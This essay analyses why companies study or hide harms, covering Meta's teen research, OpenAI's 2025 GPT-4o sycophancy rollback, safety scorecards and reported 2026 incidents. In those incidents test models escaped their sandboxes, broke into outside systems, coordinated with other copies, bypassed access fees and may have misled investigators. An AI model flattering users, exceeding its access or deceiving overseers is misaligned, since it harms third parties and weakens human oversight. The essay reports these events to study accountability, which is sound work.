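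People compared Facebook with the tobacco industry within days of the 2021 leak, as Brown (2021), in *Facebook has known for a year and a half*, noted. The legal incentives are similar, but the evidence of harm is much weaker. Smoking kills up to half of long-term smokers, while experiments in which people leave Facebook find small average effects. (A small average could still hide serious harm to a vulnerable minority.)

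### Reasons to look anyway

The law does not always excuse ignorance. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that asbestos manufacturers must test their products and know what an expert would know. The ruling gives victims limited help, because they may still have to prove what the missing tests would have found.

Courts can also punish wilful blindness. In 2011 the Supreme Court said this requires believing that a fact is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If Sattizahn is right that Meta removed questions about emotional harm after getting worrying answers, its conduct came close to this. If a company never ran the first survey, wilful blindness would be much harder to prove, and the best evidence of the company's motive might be confidential legal advice. In the invented example, if a company had to pay $1 billion whether or not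 it had studied the feature, the study would save it $30 million on average, minus the cost of the research.

Concealing a finding can also do a company more legal harm than the finding itself. The states' deception claims depended on the difference between Meta's research and its public statements, and would have been much weaker if Meta had published the research. Hospitals offer some evidence that disclosure reduces lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits (Kachalia et al., 2010). Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may explain only part of the drop.

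However, as with accounting fraud, the public learns about concealment only when it fails. The tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, but only after decades of profitable sales and several leaks. The events that led to Meta's settlement also began with a leak.

A 2023 Instagram presentation reported that teenagers whose use of the app interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it. Meta therefore also had a commercial reason to study this problem, at least where it drove users away.

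### Three remedies and their costs

Courts could keep a company's self-criticism out of lawsuits. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge protected the minutes of hospital meetings about patient care, reasoning that doctors would otherwise speak less frankly. Most courts have refused to extend this protection to other companies. In 1992 an appeals court ordered a cruise line to hand over its safety reviews, partly because it thought companies would do these reviews anyway to avoid accidents. Legislatures have protected some medical reviews and, in several states, environmental audits. If Meta had had this protection, it might have done more research, but the states might not have been able to use any of it as evidence.

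The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. Under its policy, a company that discovers a violation through a systematic audit must generally report it within 21 days and fix it within 60. The EPA then waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy doesn't cover violations that caused serious harm, and it doesn't stop victims from suing.

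Suppose a violation saved a company $1 million and, if discovered, would cost it that $1 million plus a $4 million fine. If the EPA has a 10% chance of discovering it, staying silent costs $500,000 on average, while reporting costs $1 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 20%, or if the company saved very little. Consistent with this, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that companies mostly reported minor violations, many of them paperwork failures. Short and Toffel (2008) found that factories were more likely to report after recent attention from regulators.

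The EPA got much more from a look-back review of old company records. In 1991 it offered to cap fines at $1 million per company for chemical manufacturers that searched their files for unreported evidence of serious risks, and they handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. This suggests how much evidence can accumulate in company files, though many of the studies probably revealed no great danger.

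A government can also require research. Drug makers must run trials, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to children and mental health every year and pay for outside audits. A company doesn't look guilty for doing research that the law requires. But a required study can be too small or too short to find much, as the early Vioxx trials were. Small companies may also struggle to pay for research that Meta could easily afford.

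### How far the case applies to AI

AI developers publish more of their own adverse findings than Meta did. They routinely report in system cards that a model deceived its testers or helped with a dangerous task. This makes it harder to accuse them of hiding what they know, although a published result can still help someone who sues over the harm itself. Publishing may also hurt their business less. A test showing that a model can break into computer networks may worry the public but also impress customers, whereas evidence that Instagram upset teenagers did not help Meta sell advertising.

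Research on how chatbots affect their users puts AI developers in a position much closer to Meta's. If a developer found that its chatbot made lonely people more dependent, fixing the problem might reduce use of the product, and the finding could help families who sue. Lawsuits over ChatGPT and the US Federal Trade Commission's demands for AI companies' records give developers' lawyers more reason to worry about what researchers write down. A developer could respond by not studying the questions most likely to produce damaging answers.

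## The GPT-4o update of 2025 and testing under competition

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The accounts describe in unusual detail how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it.

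### What the tests measured

Developers shape a model's behaviour by having it write many answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This change and several others had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

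Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback makes up 20% of the total, flattery lowers the score by 1 point, so training discourages it. Raising that share to 50% means flattery adds half a point and training encourages it. The change happens at 40%, so a few small adjustments can reverse what the model learns.

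Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help, though some covered questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. Experts on its staff then talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions of a product. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used ChatGPT.

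The A/B test could show whether people liked the answers when they read them. A user whose bad business plan gets warm praise may press thumbs-up, then lose money on the plan months later.

### A missing test and a vague warning

None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had prohibited sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Cost was probably not the obstacle, because tests for sycophancy already existed. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had published such tests in 2023 and found that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one.

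OpenAI also launched the update despite a warning from some of its expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to good test scores and to users who liked the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The warning was much weaker than the ones at Boeing, where a test pilot had judged a specific failure catastrophic. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 23% chance of a serious fault, up from 10%. That may not justify cancelling the update, but it does justify a few more days of work. OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it. It could also have asked the testers what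 felt wrong and built a quick test for it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI took about a day to withdraw a faulty model, while the American grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. Where users notice a fault quickly and it does little lasting damage, a developer can reasonably release a model to a few people, watch what happens and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This approach works badly for harms that build up over weeks and for faults that users enjoy.

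### What OpenAI admitted and changed

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. It attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May, within a week of the withdrawal, and admitted the missing test and the decision to launch despite the testers' unease. In a blog post of the same name, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) said he had criticised the first account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one.

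OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block launches over problems with deception or personality, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It would let some volunteers try certain updates early, and would explain the known limits of small updates as well as large ones. The last promise matters because OpenAI published system cards only for major launches, and it had not announced this update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

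OpenAI kept at least the first promise. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included a sycophancy test, and the new model's sycophancy score was about a third of GPT-4o's. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, so many users complained about losing the older model that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. With a fault like sycophancy, some customers give the developer a reason not to fix it.

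### The lawsuits

The faulty update was in use for less than a week, so lawsuits over GPT-4o mostly concern other versions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself two weeks before the update, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week in 2024 to launch GPT-4o ahead of a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

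MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists seven further suits in California, with claims including wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that there were dozens of private suits by October 2026.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. The state treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. OpenAI also received a subpoena from several states that month while preparing to go public.

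On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, as reported in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

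If that last claim succeeds, a developer that advertises its testing will need to be able to defend it. The developer could respond by testing more or promising less. OpenAI's second account of the April update may also help plaintiffs, so a lawyer might now advise against publishing a similar account.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

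OpenAI has so far continued to publish awkward findings despite being sued, whereas lawsuits apparently stopped Meta from doing so. In October 2025, two months after the Raine suit, the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

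### Less time to test

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

A company can shorten its testing without being careless. In the invented example from the start, a test costs $10 million and a month's delay costs $30 million, while the test saves the company $21 million on average. If automation cut the delay to a week, the total cost would fall to $17.5 million and the test would pay for itself. But if the faster test were only half as likely to find the flaw, it would save the company $10.5 million, and society would lose $58.5 million of the longer test's benefit.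 Whether the shorter test is good enough depends on how much it misses, which outsiders can't see.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, examined the related problem of how much companies use a model themselves before outsiders have tested it. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how internal use and outside testing overlapped, and that it said outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, which takes longer than running the model through a set of questions.

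American law still sets no minimum period for testing, but developers slowed some training in 2026, after that summer's testing incidents. Demis Hassabis proposed a review of up to 30 days. This would give outside testers more time than OpenAI reportedly gave some of them in 2025, provided that the new standards body has enough staff to use it.

### Permission to follow a rival

Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which precautions to take as its models become more dangerous. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.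 Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since 2024.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival's unprotected model already lets anyone plan a cyberattack, a careful developer prevents few attacks by restricting its own model, and it loses customers to the rival. Such a clause might even discourage a company from being the first to drop its safeguards, because its rivals could then drop theirs. Suppose a developer would gain $3 billion of business by dropping its safeguards alone, but only $500 million if its rivals followed, and expects a penalty of $1 billion either way. If it knows that its rivals would follow, it expects to lose $500 million overall by dropping them.

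But the penalty would probably shrink if every company did the same, since customers would have no safer alternative and a regulator would have to act against the whole industry. If it fell to $300 million, the developer would go ahead. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, and has a financial interest in the answer.

No developer appears to have announced relaxing a safeguard under one of these clauses. But the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, with Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. One reviewer summed up the position of all the developers as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that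 they would support a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify.

### Late and missing system cards

Several developers released important models in 2025 before publishing the results of their safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling this first release experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

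Researchers can still learn from a document that comes out three weeks late, but many customers have chosen a model by then. The developer also avoids having journalists read the worst results on launch day. The exemptions at Google and OpenAI depended on labels the companies applied themselves, "experimental" and "not frontier".

By late 2026 the leading American developers usually publish a system card when they release a major model, partly because since January California has been able to fine large developers that release a new frontier model without a safety report. Timing was the easiest part of the problem to fix, because anyone can check whether a document appeared on launch day, while the quality of the testing it describes is much harder to check.

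### Two scorecards

Two organisations regularly score developers on how much they publish or how safely they behave. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by university researchers, measures only disclosure. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model and its release; and 36 its use. One indicator is whether the developer tests a model for risks before release and publishes the results at release.

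The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Most companies published some results of risk tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

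The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since then is partly due to new indicators and a different set of companies, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. But the size of the fall varied widely between companies. Amazon lost 2 points and OpenAI 14, while Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, since a developer can earn points for reporting its water use.

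The Future of Life Institute grades safety more directly. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected information on nine companies from public documents, news reports and its own survey, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the results alongside those of the July and December 2025 editions.

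| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The leaders' scores have barely changed since December, and with so few graders, a change of a few hundredths is not meaningful. In risk assessment, the area closest to internal safety evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+. The reviewers thought companies defined dangerous abilities too narrowly, and they found almost no independent checking of the companies' tests.

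Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That explains some missing safeguards, but not why Mistral has no published safety framework. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of its graders share its concerns. A different panel might have been more generous, but would probably have ranked the companies similarly.

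A more basic limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. The area for current harms also relies heavily on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that their real safety decisions depended on internal tests, user logs and feedback rather than benchmarks, and one thought companies often publicised benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a good benchmark score may be weak evidence of how carefully a company tests.

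### Whether rankings make companies disclose more

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The best evidence that such pressure can work comes from the transparency index. Between its first two editions, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the researchers had begun asking companies to write reports for the index, so some may have disclosed more because the researchers asked. Companies could also easily reverse these gains. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported the energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

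Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. IBM and the two companies just behind it sell mainly to businesses, which fits the earlier finding that business customers give developers the strongest commercial reason to be careful.

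Five of eight companies answered the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine answered the latest one. For the first time, xAI, whose score had fallen in both of the last two editions, did not reply. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, nonetheless told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now answer it.

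In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores then rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, although Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the effect on illness. County inspectors went into the kitchens, and restaurants could not refuse to be graded. The AI scorecards, by contrast, mostly grade documents that the companies wrote, so a developer can raise its score by publishing more about its tests without improving them.

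## The 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Scorecards can't reflect a failure that the company itself hasn't noticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during safety tests of hacking ability, in some cases months earlier. The models had reached the internet from test environments that should have had no connection to it. Both companies published detailed timelines of how they found out and when they told the public.

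### Who noticed first

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, starting about 11 July. According to Willison, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

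OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed a model using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other copies. In early July, similar activity knocked out an internal service. The managers who handled the outage did not see why the messages mattered. They had the service repaired, testing resumed, and within days the models had got out again. As at Boeing, the warning signs were spread among people in different parts of the company.

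Anthropic had not noticed any incidents before it searched for them. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review of past tests on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days before. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, an outside company, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left an internet connection open. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the break-ins.

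The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had monitored some risky tests as they happened, but had generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards. A sample of one run in 100 would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. But searching all the runs took roughly a day, so the effort required can hardly explain why Anthropic had not done it before.

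Anthropic had looked hard for other problems that spring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. The company admits that this work overlooked its tests, "third-party evaluations above all". Faulty training tasks can teach a model to cheat, which customers would dislike, whereas the break-ins harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. This difference may partly explain why Anthropic found the faulty tasks before the break-ins, though it may simply have assumed that the test environments were closed.

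### What the first accounts left out

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The company found it in August, before the outside evaluation group METR began its investigation, because collecting records for METR turned up test runs that the search had overlooked. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September. By then it had searched about 481 million records, using a quick scan to pick out 9.2 million for a model to examine, and had found nothing else as serious.

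Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently believed the real systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September it said the models had been biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and had behaved recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and said it had been in a hurry to disclose. The milder July explanation had also suited the company, which included it in a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

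OpenAI released information more slowly. Its first post gave preliminary findings and did not mention what its staff had seen in May. Several days later, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, was among those asking for one, so that others could learn from the case. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post (Fortune, 2026). They disclosed that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI included the May warning in its full account on 26 August, five weeks after the first disclosure.

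Both companies withheld the names of some affected organisations, and Anthropic withheld most of its records to protect those organisations. In July it promised to publish one record within a week, but it seems to have done so only in September. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a break-in can help the next attacker. But secrecy also means outsiders have to trust much of the company's description of how serious an incident was.

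### Which other developers looked

Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records. In early August, Meta became the third large developer to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during a test, as Nolan reported. Irregular had made a configuration error in that test too. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test by the institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

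All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* therefore describes them as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate failures. Developers that share a supplier can learn from one another's disclosures where to look for similar problems.

No large developer seems to have publicly refused to do a look-back review, but only Anthropic appears to have published how many records it searched and what it found. Under the unraveling argument, a company that had searched thoroughly and found nothing would want to announce this. The lack of such announcements may mean that few companies have searched or that their lawyers see little benefit in discussing the subject, and customers can't tell which.

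In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, describing four kinds of misbehaviour during tests and the company's own use of its models. In one, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, a model got around a requirement to pay a fee or enter an access code for data. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, so the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have.

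The October report is closer to the near-miss reporting aviation relies on than the July disclosures were. Anthropic says it wants to publish such reports more often, alongside its system cards and the risk reports it issues every three to six months. But it still decides which minor cases to include, so a rise in the number it reports could mean worse behaviour or a more thorough search.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

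OpenAI let outsiders investigate its incident while its own inquiry was under way. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. They had planned on two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They eventually received about 1,300 records of individual model runs, up from about 285, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

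METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI had investigated and planned to fix the problem. They could study the models' behavior, but not why OpenAI had failed to act on what its staff saw in May, which would have revealed more about the company's incentives.

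METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because the records were too long for three people to read. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. METR found that this model often accepted the attacking models' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

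OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' private reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR could say whether a removal mattered, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR also changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

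METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers, and that it worried a damaging report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. Unlike an auditor under the auditee-pays model, METR had no fee at stake, but it still risked losing access.

The investigation was still valuable. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He found METR's report far more revealing. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for more in future investigations, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training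 data. Even with all of this, the developer would still decide whether to invite investigators, whereas the NTSB investigates a crash without needing the airline's consent.

### What the companies gave up

Both companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also expanded its automated monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

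Anthropic paused outside tests of the hacking abilities of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, but some tasks still needed a manual review or a better monitoring tool. In early September Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

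These pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time for safety, even though time is usually what it can least spare. But OpenAI had a second reason to pause, because early tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. The pauses also partly overlapped, which would have reduced how many customers each company lost to the other. Neither company has published how much its pause cost.

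Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She thought developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios warned that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts lasted. It also listed several senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. If they were among those most willing to delay a launch, OpenAI may find it harder to pause next time.

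### The FTC investigation

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

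Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each set of demands ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was presenting itself to investors before its share sale. Anthropic had warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It also expected the government to keep giving it disproportionate attention.

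The FTC can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. It may therefore compare a company's advertised safety claims with its own records, as the states did with Meta. A look-back review produces records that are useful for this comparison. The FTC has said it will send demands to more organisations. If these include outside evaluators such as METR, developers will have to assume that anything they show an evaluator could also reach the government.

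The disclosures may not have caused the investigation, since OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest AI developers and the FTC might have examined them anyway. Disclosure also did not always lead to a subpoena. Meta had disclosed a break-in too, but by late October the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC said that people at other companies had received demands to testify, but did not name them. Even so, a developer that has kept quiet about its tests has so far had less trouble than the two that published the most.

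### Did one disclosure lead to another?

The events of July support the view that reputation makes companies careful. Within two days of OpenAI disclosing a serious failure, Anthropic, its main rival, was searching its own records. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins, even though two of the victims had not noticed. It also praised OpenAI for publishing and pointed out that its own review had been proactive, which suggests that it saw some reputational benefit in going public.

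OpenAI's candour is weaker evidence of willingness to give bad news, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. Suppose publishing a failure costs a developer $60 million in lawyers' fees and lost business, while hiding it costs $300 million if the truth comes out. Hiding it is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. For OpenAI that chance was surely much higher by 20 July. For Anthropic it was probably lower, so its decision to publish is stronger evidence. If a government investigation adds another $60 million to the cost of publishing, hiding the failure is cheaper at any chance of exposure below 40%.

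Anthropic's search, however, is evidence against the claim that existing incentives lead developers to look. Anthropic had the records since January, and the incentives that supposedly made it careful were already in place. Its estimate of the chance of finding something changed in July. If a search costs $1 million and finding an old break-in early saves $20 million, the search is worthwhile when the chance of finding one is above 5%. A manager who put that chance at 1% before OpenAI's disclosure might well have raised it to 20% afterwards. One company's bad news can therefore prompt a useful search at another, even if the penalty for failure stays the same.

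The weakness is that someone has to notice the first failure. Hugging Face had a security team that could detect an unusual attack, while the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July would probably have exposed the problem eventually, but the company might then have been able to choose whether to tell the public. The sequence of disclosures in July and August depended considerably on which company the models happened to attack.

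The FTC could reduce the disadvantage of disclosing first by demanding the same records from every large developer, including those that have disclosed nothing. Companies could then no longer avoid an investigation by staying silent. Alternatively, regulators could offer developers some of the protection that people in aviation receive when they report their own errors. That would be harder to justify than protecting a pilot who makes a mistake, because these failures harmed other organisations, which may want compensation.

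### Publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, calls for companies and outside evaluators to publish far more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Her main concern is the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks the current enthusiasm for auditing is premature because developers' claims about this risk are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and researchers lack settled ways to measure it. She wants investigators to work more like scientists, testing different explanations and publishing as much of their data as they can.

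Cotra gives three reasons. First, developers could learn one another's methods in enough detail to try them. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share this information privately, so they mostly learn from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough. Second, scientists outside the companies could join the debate about safety standards. They would also suffer from a catastrophe, but have less to gain from rapid development. Third, readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell whether the evaluator was competent or whether the company chose it for being friendly.

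Anthropic's change of explanation illustrates her point. In July, readers had only the company's word that its models had believed they were in a simulation. If Anthropic had published the record of the most worrying run straight away, other researchers could have challenged that interpretation weeks before the company corrected it. Anthropic released the record with its September post so that others could build on its analysis.

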